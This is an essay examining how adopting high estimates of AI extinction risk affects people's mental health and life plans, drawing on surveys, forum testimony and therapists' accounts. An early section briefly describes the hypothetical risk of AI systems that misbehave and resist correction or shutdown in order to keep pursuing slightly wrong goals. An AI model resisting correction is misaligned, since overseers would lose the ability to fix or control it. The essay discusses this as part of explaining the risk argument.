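# Psychological and Life-Plan Changes Reported by People Who Adopt High Estimates of AI Risk

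## What is a high estimate of AI risk, and what would show that it changed a life?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, for instance if people lose control over their own affairs and never regain it. Some people have come to think this has a substantial chance of happening within their lifetime. Many of them report anxiety, grief or a new sense of purpose, and some have changed their careers, savings or plans for children. It is less clear whether the belief caused those changes, or whether the harm believers may suffer is a good reason to avoid the arguments.

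People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's own probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A timeline is a person's expectation of when AI will match or surpass humans at most tasks, and a short timeline puts that within about a decade. A short timeline and a high p(doom) don't always go together, since someone may expect such AI by 2030 and think it will go well, or expect it in 2070 and think it will kill everyone. Below, "high estimate" means a p(doom) of about 10% or more within the person's expected lifetime. This cut-off is a convention, and the period matters as much as the percentage. If the yearly chance stays constant, 10% within the next ten years means about 34% over forty years, while 10% by 2100 means about 1.4% over the next ten.

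Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, including designing better AI. They train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that developers cannot program AIs to behave as they would like and that the systems often misbehave severely. The basic worry is that a system with slightly wrong goals and greater abilities than its makers might resist correction, since almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources (specialists call this instrumental convergence). If AI also speeds up AI research, people may have little time to notice the problem, and a developer who would like to slow down fears that a less careful rival will not.

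Sceptics reject one or more of those steps. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. About half (51%) expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

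### Who holds a high estimate

AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading venues. One version of its question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who saw that wording. A minority with much higher estimates pulls the mean up, and Field puts the share of respondents above 10% at roughly 40%. The typical researcher in 2023 therefore did not hold a high estimate, but a large minority may have. The question set no time limit, so the answers don't show how much of the risk respondents expected within a lifetime.

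Only 15% of the researchers contacted replied to the survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives fairly good evidence against this. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This last result also means that some of the estimates behind the 5% median came from researchers who had barely considered the subject.

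Forecasters give lower figures, and for a milder event. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Most of humanity could survive such an event. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's answer depends heavily on the speed of progress. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the figure is 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

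The panel's timelines are not short either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, expected it in 2047. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. It expected the best model at the end of 2026 to handle software tasks of about 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate, and one model had reached 3.1 hours by early May, before the survey closed.

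People inside the AI companies have given higher numbers. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in the thread that AI's own developers sincerely think it could "kill us all" before 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post and the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own figure above 10% within the next decade. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know his probability of literal extinction but called the pace terrifying, so a person can be alarmed without having a p(doom). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, described Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% that researchers gave in 2022 when asked about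 losing control of AI. The two figures are less comparable than that suggests, because Hubinger's covered ten years and the researchers' had no time limit.

It is hard to say how well these people represent their colleagues. Marks wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority, but that is one insider's impression, and people who agree with a resignation letter are more likely to reply to it. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, attributed the thread's enormous reach partly to the fact that fear sells, and traced the 10% figure in circulation to Hubinger's post. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public figures' estimates of the probability of "doom", which range from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, though they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

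Pollsters rarely ask the American public for a probability. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reports a mid-September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. At the end of that month, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but someone can be very concerned about a 1% chance. The most strongly worded result is from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If "likely" is taken literally to mean more than 50%, over a quarter of the electorate would be far above the median AI researcher.

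### Hearing, examining, dwelling, believing, acting

Whether to take those voters literally depends on a distinction that surveys and memoirs tend to blur. Dorota, an invented example, is 34 and teaches chemistry at a secondary school.

In September she sees Coxon on television, thinks "another one", and goes back to her marking. She has heard the claim but not examined it, though she would tell a pollster that she was concerned. In the winter a colleague talks her into reading a book on the subject and two replies to it. She works out which step she doubts (she does not see why a trained system should have goals of its own) and settles on 3%. She has now examined the claim, but she does not dwell on it and sleeps well. The following year she has a daughter and starts lying awake picturing the end of the world, although her figure is still 3% and she has read nothing new. She is dwelling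 on an outcome that she does not expect. Later, new results change her mind about the step she doubted, and her p(doom) rises to 15%, which is a high estimate. She keeps her job, her pension and her summer plans, partly because she still thinks catastrophe is unlikely and partly because she cannot think what a chemistry teacher would do about it.

Dorota might leave teaching to work on AI policy because of her 15% estimate. Or she might take the policy job because it paid better, then pick up the estimate from her new colleagues. Anyone who met her afterwards would find the same belief and the same job in both cases, and in the second would probably assume, wrongly, that the belief had led to the job.

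Survey data show the same gaps. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says 21% had heard of it, which does not fit its own table.) Many of these experts hold an opinion about the conclusion without knowing one of the main arguments for it. Jain found that only 6% of voters named AI among their two top issues, and that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Choosing a political priority is a weak form of action, and quite a few of these voters may have clicked "likely" without much belief behind it. Still, such a gap is not surprising. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites the well-documented gap between attitudes and behaviour, as with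 people who report serious worries about online privacy but do little to protect it.

People can also act on AI risk without a high estimate of it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing such a request makes sense for someone who puts the risk at 2% as well as for someone who puts it at 40%.

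### What would count as evidence

Most of what we know about the personal effects comes from first-person testimony, press profiles and small surveys. Testimony is the best evidence of what it is like to hold the belief, and one honest account is enough to show that at least one person is affected. But it doesn't show how common the experience is. It also doesn't establish the cause, because an author's explanation of her experience is a belief she formed afterwards, often for an audience that shares it.

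Press profiles can include evidence that a belief is sincere. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before his equity would have vested, and people seldom give up that kind of money for a belief they don't hold. But reporters look for striking cases and are unlikely to profile a woman who raised her p(doom) to 15% and kept teaching chemistry, so press coverage will make the belief look more disruptive than it is, by an unknown amount. Small surveys also count people whose lives changed little, if those people respond, but most of these surveys question people only once, after they already hold the belief.

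Saying that the belief changed Dorota means comparing her with a version of herself who has the same temperament, job and baby but never came to hold the 15% estimate. That version doesn't exist, so a researcher has to use a substitute, either Dorota at an earlier date or a similar person without the belief. Both can mislead, because Dorota had no child at the earlier date and the similar person may differ from her in whatever made her receptive to the idea.

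That last difficulty is a selection effect, a pattern that arises from who enters a group or answers a survey rather than from what happened to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people with high estimates have serious anxiety, compared with 20% of others the same age. If 35% of the people with high estimates would have been anxious anyway, because anxious people take up frightening ideas more readily, then the belief accounts for 5 points of the 20-point gap and selection for the other 15. Someone who had only the 40% and 20% figures from a survey couldn't tell how much of the gap the belief caused.

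In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, before and after he spoke. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded was 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%. The assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded explains part of the difference, as do the years between the surveys, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend an event about this book. The sample was also limited to those who completed both polls, 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room.

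The before-and-after design removes some of the problem because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. The median rose to 70%, but the answer choices were broad bands, which exaggerates the jump. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher answer afterward and none gave a lower one. There was no comparison audience that heard a different talk, so we can't tell how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from the wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room.

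Field's survey supplies the missing random assignment by giving each expert one of four passages at random, including a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading, and their temperament did not affect which passage they received. But the survey measured only their opinions a few minutes later. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to spend a decade believing that the world may end, so to study effects on careers, savings and children they will have to rely on people who came to the belief on their own. The most useful comparison group would probably be people who examined the same arguments just as closely and arrived at an estimate of 2%. They have similar curiosity and reading, and often the same friends, though whatever led them to the lower estimate may also help them sleep.

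## What do people say the belief feels like?

People who think AI may kill everyone describe different feelings about it, and some describe hardly any. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) describes her own reactions, and those of about half a dozen friends and acquaintances, to the thought that humanity might not survive the next decade or two. She posted the essay in March 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. She doesn't give anyone's p(doom), so some of them may not hold a high estimate.

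### Fear, low mood and vertigo

Hutchinson's greatest fear is that her son won't reach adulthood. Not long before she wrote, a friend's spouse had learned of a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal, and the news hit her hard. She isn't confident that the risk from AI is as low as 1%. In the abstract, she thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of trillions of years of value, but emotionally she keeps coming back to her son. She has avoided looking into futures in which AI causes lasting suffering because she can't bear to imagine him in one.

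Ulf Graf, who lectures on global catastrophes, replied under the essay that he thinks every day about the chance that his own two-year-old won't grow up, but that it doesn't bother him much. He wrote that his son started life in neonatal intensive care with worse odds, and is more likely than not to reach old age. "More likely than not" could mean a risk of 5% or 45%, but Graf calls the risk unacceptably high, so his calm doesn't come from thinking the danger is trivial. He had a lot of anxiety when he was younger and says he got over it. Two parents are too few to settle much, but something besides the size of the risk must explain why one can live with the thought and the other is afraid it would break her.

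People don't always feel the risk as soon as they believe in it, either. One of Hutchinson's friends had talked to others about the risk, but only felt its impact when someone in a similar family situation reacted strongly to it. That conversation may not have changed the friend's estimate. Another person had a couple of months of low mood and depression after AI progressed faster than they had expected. This case is more informative than most because the change of mood followed an identifiable event. However, the account is second-hand, and Hutchinson doesn't describe what else was going on in that person's life.

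A third friend compares his situation to walking across a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything is normal, but sometimes he looks down and vertigo overwhelms him. He is naturally cheerful and finds this more disorienting and stressful than harrowing. Hutchinson recognises the feeling in herself. She likes to know what is coming, and the idea of a century's worth of change happening in a year terrifies her.

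People can feel this kind of vertigo without having a high p(doom). Luisa Rodriguez interviews guests for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to use their careers to tackle large global problems. In a 2026 episode, she said that the world might change beyond recognition within a few years, and that this scares her even if the change is for the better.

Some people feel very little. Hutchinson suggests that they may think about the risk only intellectually, since it is hard to take in something one has never experienced. Rodriguez similarly says that her own death doesn't sink in or feel real. People who feel little might be holding off fear or might have none, and they may not know which. Numbness is probably underrepresented in the testimony, because people who feel nothing have little reason to write an essay about it.

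### Guilt, helplessness and isolation

Rodriguez herself struggles with guilt. She told her guest, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, that rest can feel undeserved. She attributed this partly to wanting people to admire how hard she works and partly to "a bit of a saviour complex", the sense that she might be one of the few people who can make a difference. Greenberg's team had surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and one respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". To feel this guilt, a person must not only have a high estimate of the risk but also think that her own effort could reduce it. Greenberg pointed out that someone who thought she couldn't make any difference might feel relieved of responsibility.

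Believing that you can't do anything about the risk doesn't seem to bring much relief. The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, describes an anxious woman he calls Bella, who thinks AI may be extremely dangerous and that there is nothing she can do. She can't tell whether she has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious, because even her therapist doesn't understand her. One reader commenting on the essay mentions mental health problems among people who know about the risk but are in no position to help. Most people who come to a high estimate are probably in that position, but Rodriguez and Greenberg's respondents are not, so their accounts may contain more guilt and less helplessness than is typical.

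Ordinary decisions can also become difficult. One parent Hutchinson spoke to used to know what each stage of raising a child would look like but no longer does, and finds it hard to choose between options that are impossible to picture. Ivanov's Alex, by contrast, clearly pictures two futures but sees nothing for him to do in either. He is an engineer at an anti-ageing start-up who believes that human-level AI will either destroy the world or bring a utopia in which nobody ages. He decides his job is pointless either way and quits, then wonders whether to invest, exercise or floss his teeth. He leaves out the futures in between, where AI changes a great deal but people still grow old and need to look after their health.

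Hutchinson has heard people describe two sorts of isolation. Some live among people who don't take the possibility of upheaval seriously. Others sympathise with both sides and feel that everyone else has a tribe. Chang, an AI lab researcher whom Ivanov describes, lives far from where most people in his field work. He has a tattoo of a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. When he talks about AI safety at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives are mildly curious, and he decides that they just don't get it. Francesca, a computer scientist, finds the arguments solid but knows that many leading researchers regard believers as weirdos, and the social pressure sometimes makes her doubt her own judgement.

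Finding fellow believers doesn't always help. Therapists told Rodriguez that some patients can no longer relate well to their closest friends because they disagree about whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, or whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI. If extinction is at stake, a friend who is wrong about such a question can seem to be helping to cause it. A newcomer who commented on Ivanov's essay had found the field much less supportive than other technical fields.

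Some of the isolation may be easing. In a Quinnipiac poll about six months after Hutchinson wrote, most Americans expressed concern about human survival, though people who say this to a pollster may still avoid discussing it with those they know.

### Excitement, purpose and gratitude

When Rodriguez first became convinced that existential risks were real, she felt a high. She thought she had learned something important and true, and that she had a chance to work on a high-stakes problem that few people took seriously. The ideas were also interesting, almost like a good science-fiction novel. She finds it awkward to admit feeling this way, but the therapists she consulted told her it was common.

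Greenberg wasn't surprised, because he thinks people in many domains are drawn to special knowledge that bears on the fate of the world. Such knowledge, in his view, can give life meaning and connects people with others who share it. His explanation applies equally to true and false beliefs. If the belief is attractive in these ways, some people may adopt or keep it partly because they enjoy it. A survey of believers would then overrepresent people who enjoy believing.

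Some people keep a sense of purpose after the excitement fades. Respondents to Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, because doing something small was easier to bear than passive dread. A couple of them complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health didn't let them answer that the work had improved it. Some people describe both distress and benefit. Rodriguez calls the work a source of incredible meaning in the same conversation in which she describes her guilt. One reader of Hutchinson's essay often feels isolated and hopeless when dwelling on the risk, but is proud to belong to a community of people who are giving everything they can, and ends up feeling more connected and hopeful.

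People seem to get purpose and community more from the work and the people around them than from the belief itself. Dorota, with her 15% estimate and her chemistry classes, would get little of either. These reports also come from people still in the field. Some who found the work unbearable may have left before Greenberg's team sent out its questions, which would make those who stayed look more contented than everyone who started.

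Gratitude, by contrast, doesn't depend on having a job or fellow believers. Graf thinks knowing about the risks has made him a more attentive father and more grateful for every moment with his son. When Hutchinson gets caught up in the fear, she thinks about what a happy child her son is and how good it is that he has got to be alive. Her gratitude doesn't remove the fear, and she still avoids thinking about the subject for long.

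### What therapists see

Rodriguez describes the early high from her own experience, but her account of what follows comes mostly from a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risks. They told her that after the high, some patients enter "a kind of chronic, low-grade emergency state". These patients check X and news sites compulsively and feel that they can't slow down, because they believe there isn't much time before things go catastrophically wrong. Over the years the stress can turn into burnout, and some people alternate between working intensely and collapsing. Others find that the problem is harder than they had thought and become hopeless, or decide that nothing they do matters. In her introduction to the interview, Rodriguez compares fear to an alarm meant to set off short bursts of drastic action, and the patients the therapists describe seem to have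 that alarm on all the time.

This sequence may not be typical of people who hold the belief, because therapists meet people who want help. Someone whose early excitement settled into contented work, or faded into indifference, has no reason to book an appointment. The therapists' patients also have demanding jobs, which burn out many people who have never thought about extinction.

Two of Ivanov's remaining cases raise the same doubt. Dmitry, a student, thinks about AI safety all the time and neglects the rest of his life until he burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't work. Ezra applies to several AI safety organisations, is rejected by all of them, and takes a job elsewhere to pay his bills, which makes him sad. Ivanov calls the patterns he sees highly specific to people in AI safety, but an aspiring actor could have the same trouble as Ezra. Alex's and Bella's troubles look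 much more specific, since each depends on what the person thinks AI will do.

Ivanov changed every example to keep his clients from being recognised, so the tattoo and the aunt's birthday may be invented. Readers also can't check whether each pattern rests on one client or twenty. Unlike an essayist, though, a therapist can compare these clients with others who have ordinary worries. Ivanov's claim that the patterns are unusual therefore deserves some weight, even though he gives no numbers.

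### Fear of extinction and fear of losing a job

The wider press took up the subject in the autumn of 2026. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes what two therapists had said in other newspapers. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, had told The New York Times that she now regularly discussed fears about AI with clients, including those outside the technology industry, and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Mark Wilkes had written in the Deseret News of "techistential dread", the vertigo of wondering whether a new advance will create opportunities or threaten human thriving.

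Both therapists could be describing Hutchinson and her friend on the glass bridge. Six weeks later, however, Thompson spoke to the news site Tech.co about the same practice. *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that she talked about employees whose companies had abruptly become AI companies. These employees don't always feel good about the change, they keep hearing that AI will take people's jobs, and they still have to earn a living. Some of what sounded in October like dread about humanity's future may have been worry about losing their income.

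The word "existential" adds to the confusion. AI researchers use it for extinction and comparable losses, while therapists have long used it for questions of meaning and mortality. Ivanov, for example, traces Alex's despair to the "existential problem" of a meaningless life. A client who asks what her purpose is now that a machine writes better than she does has an existential worry in the therapist's sense, even if she has never considered whether AI could kill her.

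Thriveworks, a therapy company, groups worries about job security, privacy, climate change and "overall existential dread" under the label of AI anxiety. The Seattle news station KIRO 7 ran the company's article under a headline about the one in four Americans who are anxious about AI (KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026)). Because the label is so broad, the figure doesn't show how many of them fear extinction. The company also has some interest in keeping the label broad, since it sells therapy.

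One difference between the fears is what would relieve them. If AI progress stopped for good tomorrow, Hutchinson would have much less reason to fear for her son, but a copywriter whose employer is already replacing staff with existing tools would be no better off. Guaranteeing the copywriter's income for life would ease her worry about rent, but Hutchinson would be as frightened as before.

The guaranteed income would not remove a third fear either. MindSite News' *What Was I Made For?* (2026) describes a "competence crisis", in which people who spent decades building a skill watch a machine produce the same thing instantly. They fear irrelevance, which is in one respect worse than exploitation, because an employer who exploits people at least needs them. This fear can resemble Alex's sense of pointlessness, but Alex quit because he expected the whole world to end or be transformed, whereas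 a person can feel irrelevant even if the world stays much the same.

The same person can have all three fears, and one can lead to another. Someone who starts reading about AI because she is worried about her job may well come across the extinction arguments. A therapist who asked only whether a client was anxious about AI would not learn which of the fears the client had.

Fear of AI also mixes with other current fears. *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026), a report on online talk about the end of the world, groups an AI takeover with nuclear war and financial collapse. Someone who dreads all three may feel a general sense of doom about whatever is in the news, and changing her mind about AI might not help her much.

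Some of the fear outside the field does seem to be about AI in particular. In *Some of All Fears*, the commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) mentions a listener who wrote in to scold him for not speaking up for ordinary people "terrified by AI risk". Sharp, a critic of the alarm, described the public conversation in the ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic as absurd and irresponsible, but he also called anxiety about AI rational. His anecdote is weak evidence, because the listener was speaking for other people and Sharp was summarising the listener.

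### Severe breakdowns

The most serious episodes in these accounts are a couple of months of depression and Dmitry's collapse. The press has reported worse episodes under the name "AI psychosis", which refers to psychiatric crises apparently caused or worsened by prolonged chatbot use. News outlets have reported dozens of such cases, according to Columbia Magazine. They are not evidence about what a high estimate of AI risk does to people, because such a crisis can happen to someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe or trusts it far too much.

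A count of news stories shows little about how common a harm is. According to the same article, roughly one in three US adults, or close to 90 million people, turn to chatbots for personal guidance. Dozens of reported cases among so many users could mean that the harm is extremely rare, or that journalists hear about only a tiny fraction of it. News stories about believers in AI risk who broke down would be even harder to interpret, because nobody has a good count of the believers.

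It is just as hard to tell from such stories what caused the illness. Psychotic illness often begins in the late teens or twenties, so some young believers would become ill whatever they believed, and delusions are commonly about whatever is on people's minds at the time. A man who becomes ill in 2026 and talks only about the end of the world may have become ill because of AI, or he may already have been ill and attached his fears to it. A psychiatrist could tell which only by knowing what he was like before he first heard the arguments.

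## How common is the distress, and does the belief cause it?

The most detailed figures come from Spencer Greenberg's 2026 survey. He told 80,000 Hours that about 60 to 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. His team gave them a list of psychological challenges and asked which they faced in their work. The median respondent picked six.

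The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough for one's job (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, also reports that 32% felt lonely or isolated, 29% picked hopelessness or depression, 28% had difficulties with other people and 22% feared death. Just over half (52%) said their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression, and most were coping with the work but finding it hard.

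A junior lawyer with no worries about AI could easily report the problems at the top of that list. Fear of death, the problem most obviously connected with expecting extinction, has the lowest figure of the nine. Some respondents may have left it unticked because they fear for their children rather than themselves, as Hutchinson does. Still, the low figure is a reason to doubt that fear of extinction explains most of the other answers.

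Some of the respondents worked on animal welfare or other causes rather than AI, and p(doom) is not among the topics Greenberg lists. Some of those who reported burnout may think AI is harmless, so 59% is not the burnout rate among people with a high estimate of AI risk. People have nevertheless used the figures as evidence about mental health in AI safety. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum cites them as evidence that mental health problems are fairly common in the field, though its author acknowledged in a note that he was assuming the AI safety respondents resembled the rest. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a later forum post, uses the same numbers to support its author's impression of burnout at an AI safety residency.

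### How far to trust the percentages

If Greenberg's team had drawn people at random, the 95% margin of error on the 54% who reported anxiety would be about 13 percentage points with 60 respondents (1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 60)). The true share would then probably lie between 41% and 67%. With 110 respondents, the margin would be about 9 points and the likely range 45% to 63%.

These margins cover only random sampling error, but the results also depend on who chose to answer. If anxious people were twice as likely as others to fill in a survey about psychological challenges, 54% of respondents would be anxious even if only 37% of the whole group were. If anxious people were half as likely to respond, perhaps because they were too overwhelmed, the same 54% would come from a group in which 70% were anxious. Surveying 10,000 people would shrink the margin of error to one point but would not reduce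 this bias.

Research on academics suggests that self-selection more often raises estimates of distress than lowers them. Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, pooled 148 studies and four databases covering 138,446 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, average symptom severity was 36 in studies that recruited whoever was easy to reach, and about 18 points lower in studies that sampled at random or surveyed everyone. The share of people above the screening thresholds differed by only 2.6 percentage points. Greenberg's percentages are therefore probably somewhat too high, though his survey also missed anyone who had already quit because of the strain.

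In a smaller study, a community organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people about their AI safety careers and then surveyed 37, 20 of whom hoped to work in AI safety but did not yet. Two-thirds of those who answered the question on loneliness had sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing such a career, and two more people always felt this way. Eighty-three percent at least sometimes had negative emotions such as low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure.

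Neither question mentioned extinction. The respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle, at 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5, followed by the lack of mentors, at 3.03. Someone trying to find work in any small field based mostly on another continent might give the same answers. The organiser, who says they have no training in statistics or social science, wanted to find out what was holding people's careers back, and the survey is better evidence about that than about how people feel when they expect a catastrophe.

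### Four explanations

Even if the 54% figure were accurate, it would not show why these people are anxious. Thinking that everyone may die could be making them anxious, or anxious people could be more likely to adopt the belief. Their jobs could be insecure and competitive enough to wear anyone down. Or believing that the stakes are enormous, whether in AI or factory farming, could lead people to work very hard and feel strained.

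Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one can lead to another. If Dorota gave up a permanent teaching post because of her 15% estimate, then lay awake worrying about her next short contract, the belief would have caused her sleeplessness by leading her to leave that post. A researcher who compared her only with colleagues on similar contracts would miss that effect. Someone deciding whether to examine the arguments would want to count it, at least if they might change jobs as a result.

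The best evidence that the belief itself causes distress is timing. Hutchinson's acquaintance became depressed after AI progressed faster than expected, and some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell when they began concrete work. If the anxiety was there before the work started, the work can't have caused it. A lifelong worrier might also feel better for having something to do, so these reports don't rule out temperament as the cause. The content of the fears is further evidence, since a parent who pictures her son not growing up is worried about AI rather than about funding. Together, the timing and the content make it very likely that the belief distresses some people, but they don't establish whether it distresses a tenth of believers or most of them.

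One commenter on the forum post about Greenberg's figures argued that people change careers and work hard because they are persuaded that AI safety is an extremely high-impact opportunity, and that the same conviction makes them anxious. On this view, the belief causes distress only in people who think their own effort matters, so the explanation cannot account for Ivanov's client Bella, who thinks there is nothing she can do. If the commenter is right, animal welfare workers should be about as strained as AI safety workers, which Greenberg's team could check by splitting the answers by cause area. A large gap between the two groups would suggest that something about AI, or about AI safety jobs, was adding to the strain.

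Temperament is harder to assess, because nobody in these surveys was questioned before coming to the belief. Greenberg describes himself as a lifelong worrier whose mind looks for things that could go wrong. One believer wrote in an online comment that part of them worried the community was a kind of group mental illness, sustained by an obsession with groundless prediction, while other parts thought the ideas made sense. A 2026 psychiatric review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, suggests that a low tolerance of uncertainty and a habit of expecting the worst may reinforce catastrophic fears about AI. That would explain why some believers suffer more than others, but a person can accept an argument without having either trait.

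### The comparison with academia

The argument that the work causes the distress rests mainly on a forum user's comparison. The user, zsolt kelly bene, compared Greenberg's respondents with early-career academics, who also tend to be young and ambitious and to work long hours. The figures for academics came from an AI model, and the original studies support some of them. The table compares Greenberg's results with figures from published sources.

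| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 29% picked "hopelessness or depression" | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Anxiety | 54% picked "anxiety or worry" | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% picked it | 50.6% of PhD students at Ghent University believed they had it |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research over work-related mental health concerns |

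The rates for depression and anxiety come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 16 studies of depression and nine of anxiety. A newer and larger analysis by Dreisoerner and colleagues put both rates at about 30%. The review *The impostor phenomenon among doctoral students* reports the Ghent figure and a rate of 56% among 130 Romanian psychology students. The 51% comes from a survey of more than 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*. Respondents chose to take part, and they answered in June and July 2020, when the pandemic had closed laboratories and frozen hiring.

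The forum comment also says that 39.3% of postdocs had symptoms of an anxiety disorder, and credits the same Nature survey. Nature's editorial on the survey doesn't include that figure. It reports that 23% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work and that another 26% wanted help. Satinsky and colleagues list a rate of 39.29%, but for depression, in a study of 119 psychology students. The match may be a coincidence. Until someone finds the source of the comment's figure, it is safer to ignore it.

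The figures in the table measure distress differently. Greenberg's respondents picked a problem from a list, while most of the PhD students filled in a questionnaire and counted only if they scored above a threshold. Many people worry about their work without coming near the threshold for an anxiety disorder, so the gap between 54% and 17% may mean very little. Greenberg's remark that very few of his respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder allows a better comparison. Taken at face value, it suggests they were healthier than PhD students, but he gave no percentage. Satinsky and colleagues also warn that screening questionnaires identify about twice as many people as clinical interviews do.

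Forum users disagreed about what similar rates of distress would mean. The user who made the comparison argued that AI safety may simply have reproduced a familiar high-pressure workplace, with long hours and competition for status. In this user's view, people in the field have a motive to overlook this, because it is more flattering to attribute their distress to the state of the world than to poor boundaries at work. Another commenter replied that academics have bad pay, no job security and too few posts for the number of PhDs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. On this argument, if people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be distressing them, and catastrophic risk is the obvious candidate.

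The first user answered that many people in AI safety live on short fellowships and temporary grants, even if some of these pay well. This greatly weakens the objection, which depended on the jobs being secure. But it doesn't establish that insecurity causes the distress, because two groups can have the same rate of anxiety for different reasons. Even if the rate in AI safety exactly matched the rate among academics, that wouldn't show that nothing was wrong, because early-career researchers have depressive symptoms two to three times as often as other people their age, according to Dreisoerner and colleagues.

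Swedish health records give much better evidence that this kind of work can damage mental health. *PhD Studies Hurt Mental Health, But Less than Previously Feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) found that about 7% of PhD students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5% for anxiety. These rates are less than a third of what surveys had suggested. Part of the difference arises because not everyone with symptoms sees a doctor, but even after adjusting for this, the rates were only 43% and 72% of the survey rates, respectively. The paper criticises earlier research for relying on small surveys that question people only once and lack a proper comparison group, and the two surveys of people in AI safety and related causes have the same weaknesses.

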